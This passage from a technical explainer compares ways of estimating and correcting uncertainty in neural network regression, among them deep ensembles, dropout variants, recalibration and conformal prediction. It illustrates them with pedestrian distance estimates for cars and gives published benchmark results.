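The average of the predicted variances represents noise in the data, and the other term, the disagreement between the networks, represents ignorance about the right weights. Averaging five Gaussians gives a mixture that can have several peaks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance because its quantiles are easier to compute.

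Training each network on a random resample of the data is a common way to make the members of an ensemble differ, but it made the results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. Adversarial training, an optional extra step, adds copies of the training inputs with each feature shifted by 1% of its range in the direction that increases the loss. It helped on some data sets.

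A footnote in the deep ensembles paper describes adding a minimum, such as 10⁻⁶, to every predicted variance for numerical stability. This also matters for safety, because it stops σ from falling below 0.001 and so limits the damage from an overconfident outlier. With standardised targets, a case with an error of 1 would then have |r| of at most 1,000, and would add at most about 120 to the average NLL over the 4,176 abalone cases. That is still a terrible score, but it is far below the single network's average of about 205 million.

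Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, trained with dropout before every layer of weights, usually on the squared error with a penalty on large weights. With dropout still on, T passes give predictions μₜ for a new input. Their average is μ*, and the predicted variance is their variance plus a constant:

σ*² = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ (μₜ − μ*)²

Gal and Ghahramani derive this rule by showing that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes a distribution over functions. The derivation also gives a formula for the constant:

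τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Here p is the probability of keeping a neuron, N is the number of training cases, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and l is a length scale that the developer assumes in advance. According to Sicking and colleagues, the constant needs tuning for each data set in practice.

Gal and Ghahramani designed Monte Carlo dropout to capture uncertainty about the model, not noise that varies from case to case. The method is attractive for its convenience, since it works on any network already trained with dropout.

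### Direct comparisons

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five small networks with published dropout results on ten standard data sets. The ensembles had the lower average NLL on eight. The gap was large for a naval propulsion plant (−5.63 against −3.80) and for data on energy use (1.38 against 1.99), but on several others it was within the reported error margins. Dropout had the lower RMSE on eight of the ten, so the ensembles' advantage in NLL came from their estimates of σ.

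This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ensembling, because the ensemble's networks predicted a variance for each input, while the dropout networks used a constant one. A smaller experiment with 20 noisy points on a cubic curve suggests that learning the variance and ensembling both help. Five networks trained on the squared error, with their disagreement as the only measure of uncertainty, did worse than networks that learned the variance. Combining five networks that had learned the variance improved the result further, especially far from the training data.

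Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2020), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, made a fairer comparison by giving both methods a variance output. Their task was depth completion, in which the network predicts a distance for every pixel of an image from a car's camera, given laser-measured distances for about 4% of the pixels. They trained on 18,930 computer-generated images and deliberately tested on different data, 1,000 real images from KITTI. They varied the number of networks or dropout passes from 1 to 32 and measured the average gap between stated and observed coverage at 100 levels.

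Adding networks steadily reduced the ensemble's calibration error, while adding dropout passes made calibration worse. The ensemble also had a consistently lower AUSE, so its σ ranked the errors better. AUSE improved at a similar rate for both methods.

The comparison was repeated on a classification task, in which the network assigns each pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes. The networks were trained on 2,975 synthetic images and tested on 500 real ones. As the ensemble grew, it went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident, while dropout remained somewhat overconfident.

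In a simpler test, Gustafsson and colleagues fitted networks to 1,000 noisy points on a sine curve and used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. This method approximates the integral over network weights from the first section very closely, but it is too slow for all but small networks. The ensembles came closer to the reference than dropout did.

They conclude that ensembles should be the new default, but acknowledge that carefully tuning where dropout is applied and how many neurons it drops might close the gap on individual tasks. For both methods, the computation needed for each prediction grows in proportion to the number of networks or passes, which is a real obstacle in a car.

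### Averaging can make intervals too wide

It may seem odd that more dropout passes can make calibration worse. But combining predictions increases the stated variance at the same time as it reduces the error, so it can easily overshoot. As we saw for dropout's sub-networks, the average squared error of the networks exceeds the squared error of their average by their disagreement, the variance of their predicted means. Suppose each network is correct about its own errors, in the sense that its average predicted variance equals its mean squared error. Averaged over many cases, the ensemble's variance is then

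σ*² = mean squared error of the ensemble + 2 × disagreement

For example, if each network is calibrated with a mean squared error of 2.25 m², and the disagreement averages 0.5 m², the ensemble's mean squared error is 1.75 m². But its combined variance is 2.75 m², which makes σ about 25% too large. So an ensemble improves calibration when its networks are overconfident, and worsens it when they are calibrated or underconfident.

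The same calculation applies to dropout passes, and it probably explains the depth completion result. Switching off half the neurons during training increases the training errors, so the network learns a larger σ from the start. Each additional pass then widens the intervals further. If this guess is right, the dropout network became underconfident, which is less dangerous than overconfidence.

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) found this kind of underconfidence on ordinary tabular data. They trained small networks to predict house prices in 20,640 Californian districts. They compared a single network with a variance output, an ensemble of ten such networks, dropout, and BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that needs less computation. All four methods overestimated their uncertainty at every coverage level, and the single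 network was the best calibrated.

With prices scaled between 0 and 1, the RMSE was about 0.1 for every method, so the ideal average variance was about 0.010. The single network and the ordinary ensemble both averaged 0.011, BatchEnsemble 0.013 and dropout 0.024. More than half of dropout's variance came from differences between passes, and its σ was about 1.5 times the ideal value.

The ordinary ensemble nevertheless had the best NLL, so the best-calibrated model didn't have the best predictive distributions. The calibration result also didn't hold on a data set of 442 diabetes patients, where the ordinary ensemble and BatchEnsemble were the best calibrated.

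Blørstad and colleagues also forecast daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. The single network had larger errors on the forecasts for which it predicted less uncertainty, which is a much worse fault than slightly wide intervals. The ordinary ensemble, BatchEnsemble and dropout all had smaller errors where σ was smaller. An ensemble can therefore help rank forecasts by their likely error even when it doesn't improve calibration.

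### Cheaper substitutes and large pretrained models

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much memory and training as one network. BatchEnsemble reduces the memory by sharing most of the weights. In an ordinary ensemble, each network has its own 1,024 weights for a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one set of 1,024 weights, and each member has its own bias terms and 64 scaling factors, one for each input and output. For the largest data set that Blørstad and colleagues used, a classification task on census data, BatchEnsemble had 7,584 parameters and the ordinary ensemble had 46,100.

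They conclude that BatchEnsemble's uncertainty estimates are comparable to the ordinary ensemble's and clearly better than dropout's. BatchEnsemble had the lowest NLL on their two forecasting tasks, although the ordinary ensemble was better calibrated on the temperature task. They also mention TabM, a 2025 network for tabular data that uses similar ideas, but its developers studied accuracy and efficiency, not uncertainty.

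Sharing weights is less clearly effective for images. Blørstad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin and co-authors in which BatchEnsemble did clearly worse than ordinary ensembles on image classification. They suspect that convolutional networks, which already reuse their weights across an image, don't allow the ensemble members to differ enough. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why BatchEnsemble also did worse with a simple feed-forward network on handwritten digits. Their own networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so their results provide little evidence about large models.

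*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025) tests five methods of estimating uncertainty with DepthAnythingV2, a large model that estimates distances from a single image. The training data for the model's predecessor included about 62 million unlabelled images. Developers can adapt DepthAnythingV2 to a particular setting by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller data set. The five methods are a variance output trained with the Gaussian NLL, a learned confidence score, dropout, repeated predictions on altered copies of the image, and a sub-ensemble. The paper tests them on images of indoor rooms, city streets and household objects, and on aerial photographs.

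The variance output looked particularly promising because it gave reliable uncertainty estimates while accuracy, training time and prediction time stayed about the same as for the unmodified model. That makes it appealing to anyone who can't run a large model five times per image.

However, it doesn't show that a variance output is better than a full ensemble. In a sub-ensemble, several output layers with different random starting weights share the rest of the network. If the shared part represents a child as a distant adult, every output layer gets the same misleading input. Even five separately fine-tuned copies would start from the same pretrained weights, so their predictions might differ less than those of five networks trained from scratch.

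The recommended model is also a single network with a variance output, the design that failed badly on the abalone data. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model may well be more stable than training a small network on a few thousand cases. But a developer who follows this advice should check the largest normalised residuals as well as the average scores.

### Wasserstein dropout

The most detailed evidence on those large residuals comes from Sicking and colleagues, who compared nine methods, including their own Wasserstein dropout. Ordinary dropout training pushes the predictions of the random sub-networks together, so their spread doesn't reflect noise in the data. Wasserstein dropout changes the loss so that the spread should match that noise, without the need for a separate variance output.

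The loss is based on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which for two Gaussians is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. One of the Gaussians describes the predictions of the sub-networks, with mean m and standard deviation s. The other describes the possible targets for the same input, but the training data contain only one target y. Sicking and colleagues therefore use y as the mean and substitute (m − y)² + s² for the unknown variance. The loss becomes

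loss = (m − y)² + [s − √((m − y)² + s²)]²

Suppose the average prediction is off by 1 m. If the sub-networks agree exactly, the loss is 2. It falls to 1.17 with a spread of s = 1 m and to 1.03 with s = 3 m. In ordinary dropout training, the expected squared error in these three cases would be 1, 2 and 10, so training would favour agreement.

By this formula alone, a larger spread always lowers the loss. Training estimates m from only five random sub-networks, which probably helps keep the spread from growing. This estimate has a variance of s²/5, which adds 0.2 to the expected loss when s is 1 metre and 1.8 when s is 3 metres. The loss is then lowest when the spread is roughly the same size as the error. In tests on straight lines with known amounts of noise, the spread matched both large and small noise levels. It also grew outside the training data in the examples that Sicking and colleagues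 plotted, much as it did for ordinary dropout.

### Nine methods on 14 data sets

Sicking and colleagues used 14 standard tabular data sets, networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and ensembles of five. They tested on held-out data and repeated this with 5 or 10 different splits. They ran the comparison themselves, so an independent replication would be more useful than another data set.

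The table shows averages over the 14 data sets. The calibration error is the paper's score, which is 0 for perfect calibration and always below 2.

| Method | Calibration error | 1-Wasserstein distance | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.83 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.80 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Dropout with learned dropout rates | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.63 | 49 | 2.8 |
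| Single network with variance output | 0.61 | 2.1 million | 14.7 million |
| Dropout with variance output | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Ensemble with variance outputs | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Wasserstein dropout | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.43 |

SWAG draws several sets of weights from a Gaussian fitted to the weights from the last part of training. The networks in the plain ensemble don't output a variance, so the ensemble's σ is only the spread of their predictions. The average RMSE was between 0.41 and 0.46 for every method, so the large differences in NLL come mainly from σ.

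A single network with a variance output looks much better than a plain ensemble on the bounded calibration error (0.61 versus 0.80). This makes sense because five networks can agree closely on the mean of a very noisy target. But the single network's average NLL is about 15 million. Nearly all of that comes from the abalone data set, whose NLL of about 205 million adds 14.6 million to the average over 14 data sets. The single network also had the best calibration error on its own training data, as we would expect if it learned σ from errors that were too small.

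Combining five such networks reduces the average NLL from 14.7 million to 0.31, mostly because the combination rule averages their variances. Suppose four networks output σ = 0.5 for some animal and the fifth outputs σ = 0.000001. The combined σ is still at least about 0.45. If the prediction is off by 1, |r| is a million for the fifth network but at most about 2.2 for the ensemble. One collapsed variance can't make the ensemble overconfident unless the other networks' variances are also too small.

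Ordinary dropout has almost the same calibration error as the plain ensemble, yet its NLL is lower than that of the ensemble with variance outputs. Dropout's constant noise term hurts calibration because it is too large for some cases and too small for others, but it also prevents σ from getting close to zero.

### What remains in the tail

Sicking and colleagues computed the expected tail loss, the mean of |r| over the worst 1% of test cases, for the three methods with the lowest calibration error. It should be about 2.9. They trained 110 models per method on 15 data sets and report the mean over these models, with the maximum in brackets here:

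| Test data | Ensemble with variance outputs | Dropout with variance output | Wasserstein dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8 (31) | 6.2 (92) | 4.7 (8.9) |
| Range of inputs held out | 9.8 (64) | 8.6 (93) | 5.9 (18) |
| Range of target values held out | 86.8 (2,268) | 44.0 (1,224) | 7.3 (94) |

For the last row, the cases were sorted by target value and split into equal parts, and the networks were tested on a part left out of training. For pedestrians, this could mean training on people up to 45 m away and testing on people between 45 and 50 m. The middle row uses the same procedure, but with the cases sorted along the main direction in which the inputs vary.

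Even on ordinary test data, the ensemble's mean tail loss is nearly three times the ideal value. Dropout with a variance output has a lower mean than the ensemble but a much higher maximum, so dropout looks safer by the mean and the ensemble by the maximum. When a range of target values is missing from training, a single model accounts for about 21 of the ensemble's mean of 86.8. The mean is taken over 110 ensembles, but a user may deploy only one, so the maximum matters at least as much. These large |r| values went with large absolute errors on average.

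Wasserstein dropout has the lightest tail in all three rows, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from its loss. Averaged over the tests with held-out ranges, its NLL is 2.29 and ordinary dropout's is 2.33, and their 1-Wasserstein distances are almost identical, at 1.203 and 1.207. The methods with a variance output did worst on these tests, with an NLL of 1,448 for the ensemble and 397 for dropout. Much of Wasserstein dropout's advantage may therefore come from not having a variance output.

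A tail loss for ordinary dropout would help to settle this. Unfortunately, the three methods were selected by calibration error, a bounded score, before their tails were examined, and ordinary dropout's error was too high for it to be included. The median NLLs of ordinary dropout, Wasserstein dropout and the two combined methods were similar, so the large differences come from data sets on which a method occasionally fails badly.

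Sicking and colleagues also tried Wasserstein dropout on the object detector SqueezeDet. On KITTI test images, the RMSE was about the same as with ordinary dropout (14.5 and 14.7 pixels), but the NLL fell from 25.7 to 6.3 and the expected tail loss from 42 to 18. The comparison included no ensemble, and ordinary dropout was a weak baseline because its σ was only the spread of its samples, without a noise term.

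Detectors trained on six road data sets, including KITTI, were also tested on blurred and noisy images. Wasserstein dropout had a lower calibration error than ordinary dropout in nine of the twelve comparisons, but a slightly higher one in both comparisons on KITTI. Even on undistorted KITTI images, its tail loss was 18, about six times the ideal value. Wasserstein dropout is the best of the tested methods on most of these scores, but a braking rule couldn't rely on the tails of its predicted distributions.

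Both the scores and the arithmetic of the combination rule give strong evidence that ensembling fixes the instability of a single network's variance output, but nobody has shown that it removes the tail of overconfident errors. The published tail losses don't include a non-ensembled network with a variance output, so we can't tell how much of the tail the ensemble removed, only that a lot was left. Sicking and colleagues think a larger ensemble is unlikely to remove it entirely. Averaging variances protects against one network whose σ is far too small, but if all five networks make the same overconfident prediction, such as placing a child at 30 m with σ = 0.5 m, the ensemble makes it too.

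## What does correction after training repair, and what does it leave?

Neither ensembles nor dropout guarantees that σ has the right size, so developers often adjust it after training, a step called recalibration. This requires a calibration set, which contains cases that the network did not train on and whose true values are known. Of the three main procedures, one adjusts σ, one adjusts the quantile levels and one adjusts the width of an interval.

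We can use the 1,000 pedestrians from earlier as the calibration set to see how these corrections handle rare, severe errors. The network predicts σ = 1 m for everyone. For 990 people, r follows a standard normal distribution. The other ten stand 20 m nearer than predicted, so r = −20. New pedestrians come from the same mixture.

### One factor for every σ

Levi and colleagues multiply every σ by the same factor s and leave μ alone:

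1. Compute r for every case in the calibration set.
2. Set s to the square root of the mean of r².
3. For each new case, output μ and sσ.

This choice of s minimises the NLL on the calibration set. Scaling σ by s makes the NLL of each case log s + r²/(2s²) plus terms that don't depend on s, and the average is lowest when s² equals the mean of r².

Correcting σ by a single factor works well if σ is wrong by about the same factor everywhere, as in the network for molecular energies whose NLL fell from 281 to −1.94. For the KITTI object detector, Levi and colleagues found factors between 1.1 and 1.2. The ENCE of the four box coordinates, measured on about 37,000 objects, was 12.6–25.4% before the correction and 4.7–8.4% after it. Chance would explain only about 2% even with 50 bins, if the errors were independent and Gaussian. Most of the remaining error is therefore probably real, and a single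 factor can't remove it if σ is too small for some objects and about right for others.

For the 1,000 pedestrians, the mean of r² is 4.99, so s = 2.23. Scaling σ by s lowers the average NLL from 2.5 to 1.3, but the whole improvement comes from the ten severe errors, which are still about 9σ from the prediction. For the 990 ordinary pedestrians, whose σ was already right, the average NLL rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

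The braking rule from earlier stops the car when μ − 3σ is below 25 m. For an ordinary pedestrian, the car stops when the predicted distance is below 28 m before the correction and below 31.7 m after it. If a person stands at 20 m and the network predicts 40 m, μ − 3σ is 33.3 m after the correction, so the car still doesn't brake.

If the network had output σ = 0.1 m for the ten, s would be about 20. Scaling would then give the ordinary pedestrians a useless σ of 20 m, while the ten would get a σ of 2 m and still be 10σ from the prediction.

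The factor also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. Sets of 1,000 cases from this population often contain as few as 5 or as many as 15 severe errors, which give factors of 1.7 and 2.6. If only one pedestrian in 10,000 had such an error, there would be a 90% chance that the calibration set contained none, in which case s would be close to 1.

### Remapping the quantiles

Kuleshov and colleagues correct the predicted probabilities instead:

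1. Compute F(y) for every case in the calibration set.
2. For each level p, let R(p) be the share of calibration cases with F(y) ≤ p.
3. For each new case, replace the predicted distribution function F with R(F).

In their example, only 80 of 100 true values lie below the predicted 95% quantile, so the procedure relabels it as the 80% quantile. They fit R with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases.

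In tests on eight data sets with 194 to 8,192 cases each, remapping reduced the calibration error (the sum of squared gaps) of an approximate Bayesian neural network on all eight, from 0.12 to 0.03 on average. For Bayesian linear regression, the error fell on six and rose slightly on two. On KITTI, Levi and colleagues found that remapping gave a lower ENCE than their single factor for the position of a box, but a higher one for its width (12.6% compared with 8.4%) and height (11.2% compared with 5.7%).

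Unlike a single factor, remapping can change the shape of the distribution. In our example, the ten severe errors have F(y) ≈ 10⁻⁸⁹, so R jumps to 1% there. The 0.5% quantile moves from μ − 2.6σ to μ − 20σ, which correctly reflects that 1% of pedestrians stand 20 m nearer than predicted. But remapping assigns the same 1% to every pedestrian, so a braking rule based on the 0.5% quantile would stop the car for anyone with a predicted distance below 45 m. A rule based on the 5% quantile would hardly change, since that quantile moves only from μ − 1.645σ to μ − 1.75σ.

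### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an interval with a coverage guarantee. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe the common version, split conformal prediction, which uses a separate calibration set of n cases. For a target coverage of 1 − α:

1. Compute a score for every calibration case, such as |r|.
2. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
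3. For each new case, output the interval μ ± qσ.

The standard score is |y − μ|, which gives every interval the same width. Using |r| makes the width proportional to σ.

Whatever the score, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains y) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. It holds for a calibration set of any size and for any network, however inaccurate. The main assumption is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with a probability of at least k/(n + 1). Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but pedestrians from two different cities may not be.

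The probability averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With one calibration set of 1,000 cases, the true coverage of the 90% intervals typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point.

For our pedestrians, k = 901 and q is about 1.69. The intervals contain about 91% of the ordinary pedestrians and none of the ten, so overall coverage is 90%. The guarantee would still hold if the ten errors were 200 m, because it depends only on the number of misses and not on their size.

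If the target coverage is raised far enough, the intervals also cover the ten outliers. At 98.9%, q is the largest |r| among the ordinary pedestrians, about 3.4. At 99%, q jumps to 20 and every pedestrian's interval becomes ±20 m. High coverage also requires a large calibration set. If n is below 1/α − 1, then k exceeds n and the procedure can only output an infinite interval, so 99.99% coverage requires at least 9,999 cases.

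| Correction | 90% interval around μ | Ordinary pedestrians inside | Severe errors inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.645 m to +1.645 m | 90% | 0 of 10 |
| One factor | −3.67 m to +3.67 m | 99.98% | 0 of 10 |
| Quantile remapping | −1.75 m to +1.64 m | 91% | 0 of 10 |
| Conformal, using \|r\| | −1.69 m to +1.69 m | 91% | 0 of 10 |

All three procedures learn from the pooled residuals and then treat everyone with the same μ and σ alike. They can correct the estimate of how large errors are on average, but they can't identify the ten. They also don't change which Gaussian predictions have the widest spreads, so a system that refers its most uncertain cases to a person would refer the same ones as before.

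### A comparison on 57 data sets

Dheur and Ben Taieb ran the largest comparison of such corrections at the time, on 57 tabular data sets. Two of their three kinds of network output a mixture of three Gaussians, one trained with the NLL and the other with the CRPS, and the third output 64 quantiles. They randomly split each data set five times, using 65% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing.

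Before any correction, the quantile calibration error varied a lot between data sets but was generally high. For the mixture network trained with the NLL, the study compared the average error on each data set with 10,000 simulated values for a perfectly calibrated model. On most data sets, the network's error was larger than every simulated value. Yet the study also reports that a significance test, corrected for the 57 comparisons, rejected perfect calibration on only 11 data sets. These results conflict, because a p-value of 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 57 is 0.0057, which is below the study's threshold of 0.01. Perhaps 11 is the number of data sets on which the test did not reject calibration.

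Dheur and Ben Taieb then compared quantile remapping and conformal prediction with methods that add a penalty to the loss during training, usually for values of F(y) that are not uniformly distributed. They chose the penalty's strength to minimise the calibration error on validation data without letting the CRPS rise by more than 10%.

Corrections after training achieved significantly better calibration for all three kinds of network. The effect on sharpness depended on the network:

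- For the mixture trained with the NLL, the training-time penalties improved calibration with little effect on the average predicted spread, the NLL or the CRPS. Remapping changed these scores more and gave a worse CRPS.
- For the mixture trained with the CRPS, remapping gave sharper predictions than penalties based on the quantile calibration error.
- For the quantile network, the conformal correction gave wider distributions than the penalties, but better calibration and a better CRPS.

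Combining a penalty with a later correction did not significantly improve calibration and tended to worsen the other scores. Fitting the correction on the training data instead of held-out data worsened calibration, though calibration still tended to be better than with the penalties.

The form of R also affected the NLL. A step function, which puts all the probability on a finite number of points, gave an infinite NLL. Straight lines between the steps still raised it substantially, while a smooth curve raised it much less.

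The study is strong evidence that recalibration improves average calibration on tabular data when the calibration and test cases come from the same source. It provides little evidence about rare failures, because the smallest data set leaves only about 20 test cases and only one of the four scores, the NLL, is highly sensitive to a severe overconfident error.

### Why remapping inherits the conformal guarantee

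Dheur and Ben Taieb also prove that one form of quantile remapping is a special case of conformal prediction. Suppose we use F(y) as the conformal score and want an upper limit that 90% of true values stay below. With N calibration cases, conformal prediction takes the k-th smallest value of F(y), where k is 0.9(N + 1) rounded up. If this value is 0.93, the predicted 93% quantile becomes the corrected 90% quantile.

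Quantile remapping takes the corrected 90% quantile from the first level p at which R(p) reaches 0.9. If we define R(p) as the number of calibration cases with F(y) ≤ p divided by N + 1 instead of N, it first reaches 0.9 at the k-th smallest value of F(y). The two procedures therefore choose the same 90% quantile, and the same argument applies to every other quantile.

This form of remapping therefore has the conformal coverage guarantee, which Dheur and Ben Taieb suggest explains why both methods are well calibrated. But the guarantee applies only to the share of true values below each corrected quantile, averaged over all cases.

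### Building the correction into training

An ordinary correction comes too late to influence what the network learns. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, therefore apply quantile remapping at every training step. For each batch of up to 512 cases, they compute F(y), estimate the density g of these values with a smooth curve, and minimise the NLL of the corrected distribution:

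loss = −log f(y | x) − log g(F(y | x))

Here f is the density the network predicts. Because the remapping can correct any error in shape that all cases share, training can focus on what varies between inputs. After training, a final remapping on held-out data restores the approximate coverage guarantee.

On the same 57 data sets, the method had a significantly better NLL than ordinary remapping and than an uncorrected network also trained on the calibration set. All the remapped networks had similar calibration, better than that of the uncorrected one, and the new method's CRPS did not differ significantly from the others. The benefit was largest for networks that output a single Gaussian. With a mixture of ten Gaussians, the improvement over the uncorrected network was no longer significant. The method nearly doubled the time each training step took.

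The remapped predictions were also sharper than the uncorrected ones, which Dheur and Ben Taieb take as a sign that the uncorrected networks were underconfident. For networks like these, which used early stopping, an average correction may therefore narrow the intervals. That would make any remaining overconfident errors larger relative to σ.

The smooth curve also limits what remapping can do about such errors. Suppose we apply the final step, with the paper's default amount of smoothing, to our 1,000 pedestrians. The curve spreads the ten severe errors over a range of low quantile levels, so the density g near zero rises only from 1 to about 1.4. This increases the predicted probability of an error of at least 20σ in that direction by less than half, from about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. A step function would raise it to 1%. The smooth version gives a better average NLL on ordinary data, but the predicted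 probability of the ten errors remains practically zero. Training with the new loss could still teach the network to predict a larger σ for such people, if the training data include enough of them and the network can recognise them.

Recent work also gives reason to check whether a network needs correcting. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four corrections to ensembles on 16 data sets without first testing whether the ensembles were miscalibrated. Besides the conflicting scores described earlier, they found that the proper scores often changed by less than 3% and some corrections made several scores worse.

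### Corrections that depend on the input

Two of those four corrections use a Gaussian process to vary the adjustment with the network's output. For example, they can enlarge σ more for distant pedestrians than for near ones. But they still apply the same adjustment to any two pedestrians for whom the network outputs the same μ and σ.

A more direct approach divides the calibration set into groups and fits a separate factor or conformal q for each. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) compares this approach, called Mondrian conformal prediction, with intervals based on a normalised score such as |r|, and examines the assumptions under which coverage holds for particular kinds of input. Coverage holds for scores based on |r| if |r| has the same distribution for every kind of input. This assumption fails for the ten pedestrians.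 Calibrating each group separately doesn't require it, because the guarantee holds within each group as long as the cases in that group are exchangeable.

Correcting each group separately can fix σ for severe errors if the grouping identifies them. If all ten severe errors are on partly hidden children, and none of the other 990 cases is a partly hidden child, a separate factor of 20 gives the ten σ = 20 m, so r = −1, and leaves the rest unchanged. The correction is weaker if the group is mixed. If only 10% of partly hidden children have the 20 m error, the group's factor is 6.4 and those errors are still about 3σ. A 95% conformal interval for the group would include them, at ±20 m.

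The system also has to recognise a partly hidden child on the road before it can apply the right correction. Each group needs at least 19 cases of its own for a 95% interval, at least 99 for a 99% interval, and many more for a stable result. If partly hidden children make up 0.1% of pedestrians, a random sample has to contain about 100,000 pedestrians to include 100 such children, so collecting these cases deliberately is cheaper.

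We could also group predictions by their predicted σ and scale each group by its own factor. This works if the network outputs σ = 0.1 m only for the ten severe errors, because a factor of 200 then gives them σ = 20 m. It fails if the network outputs 1 m for every input. Levi and colleagues considered more flexible corrections of this kind, but preferred a single factor partly because it is less likely to overfit the calibration data.

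### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano and colleagues start with a network that predicts quantiles directly, so the intervals can be wide for some inputs and narrow for others. For 90% coverage, their method works as follows:

1. Train the network to predict the 5% quantile a and the 95% quantile b.
2. For each calibration case, compute the larger of a − y and y − b. This score is the distance by which y lies outside the interval, and is negative if y lies inside.
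3. Find q from these scores as in split conformal prediction.
4. For each new case, output the interval from a − q to b + q.

If the original intervals were too wide, q is negative and the correction narrows them. The coverage guarantee is the same as before. Romano and colleagues found that without this step, intervals from neural networks could contain far fewer true values than intended. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) adopts the method because standard split conformal intervals have the same length for every input.

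The correction is still global, because it extends both ends of every interval by the same q. Suppose half the pedestrians are in full view and half are partly hidden, with error standard deviations of 1 m and 3 m. The network's half-widths of 1.3 m and 3.9 m are both about 21% too small for 90% coverage. Adding q = 0.56 m gives 90% coverage overall, but 94% for pedestrians in full view and 86% for those partly hidden. Multiplying both widths by 1.27 would have given each group 90%. The network adapts the intervals to the input, and the conformal step can make that adaptation worse.

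Romano and colleagues also describe a version that corrects the two ends of the interval separately. This is useful for a car estimating its distance to pedestrians, because the method can guarantee that at most 5% of them are nearer than the lower limit, regardless of how many are beyond the upper limit.

Alaa, Hussain and Sontag (2023), in *Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression*, calibrate each interval for a hypothetical population concentrated around the new input, so their guarantee holds locally rather than only on average. Such a method needs a useful measure of how close inputs are to each other, which is hard to define for camera images.

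### Controlling the size of a miss

Conformal methods can also limit the average of a loss other than the share of misses. This is called conformal risk control. The loss must have a known maximum B and must never increase as the intervals get wider. For intervals μ ± λσ, we choose the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ target

The added B accounts for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on that case is then at most the target.

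For a car, the loss could be how many metres nearer a person is than the lower end of the interval, capped at 20 m. With the earlier conformal intervals of ±1.69σ, the average loss over our 1,000 pedestrians is 0.20 m, almost all of it from the ten severe errors. To guarantee an average of at most 0.1 m, λ has to rise to about 12.

The size of a miss now matters, but the correction again widens everyone's interval, to ±12 m for all 1,000 pedestrians. The ten are still outside theirs, by 8 m instead of 18 m. With 1,000 calibration cases, we can't guarantee a stricter target of 0.01 m, because B/(n + 1) alone is 0.02 m. That target would need at least 1,999 cases, even if none of them had any loss. As with coverage, we could choose λ separately for each group if we had enough data.

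### Do adaptive corrections help in the tail?

The evidence for adaptive methods is mostly about efficiency, meaning shorter intervals with the same coverage. Romano and colleagues tested theirs on simulated data with varying noise and some outliers, using random forests and a target of 90%:

| Method | Coverage | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 91.4% | 2.91 |
| Split conformal, locally scaled | 91.7% | 2.86 |
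| Conformalised quantile regression | 91.1% | 1.99 |

They also report shorter intervals than competing methods across 11 real data sets. This is an advantage where the noise varies, since a fixed width is too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. But coverage and length don't measure how far the missed values lie outside their intervals, so a method can score better on both while its worst misses stay the same or get larger.

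Evidence on heavy tails after correction is less encouraging. The 33 data sets in Pernot's later collection, which come from random forests and not deep networks, had all received a correction meant to bring the mean squared normalised residual to 1. They include the one in which five outliers pushed this mean to about 820. A correction aimed at this mean can therefore leave a few extreme errors in place.

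## Does calibration survive when the data change?

The corrections in the previous section rely on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Suppose a developer measures the distances of 1,000 pedestrians, finds that the network's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, and sets the 90% intervals to ±1.645 m. The car maker then fits a camera with a slightly wider lens, so everyone looks 10% smaller. The network now estimates the distance of a person 30 m away as about 33.3 m. If the random part of the error stays the same, the intervals contain the true distance for only about 5% of people at 30 m.

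We can't detect this from the calibration set, because all 1,000 images came from the old lens. We can't detect it from the new images either, since a person at 30 m now looks almost exactly as a person at 33.3 m used to. A different change, such as a sharper lens, might have reduced the errors and made the same intervals too wide. To find out which has happened, somebody has to measure new distances or assume something about how the data have changed.

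The new lens changes the relation between image and distance, but sometimes only the inputs change. Suppose 2% of the pedestrians in the calibration data were children, and the intervals contained the true distance for 10% of the children and 91.6% of the adults, or 90% overall. On a street next to a school, where 40% of pedestrians are children, the same intervals have 59% coverage, although the network is no worse on either group. Statisticians call this covariate shift if each image still has the same distribution of distances. That condition fails if a child looks just like a distant adult in the image, because the likely distance then depends on the proportion of children.

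The range of targets can also change. In the Wasserstein dropout study, this increased the tail losses of the two methods that output a variance far more than a new range of inputs did.

### Twelve image data sets

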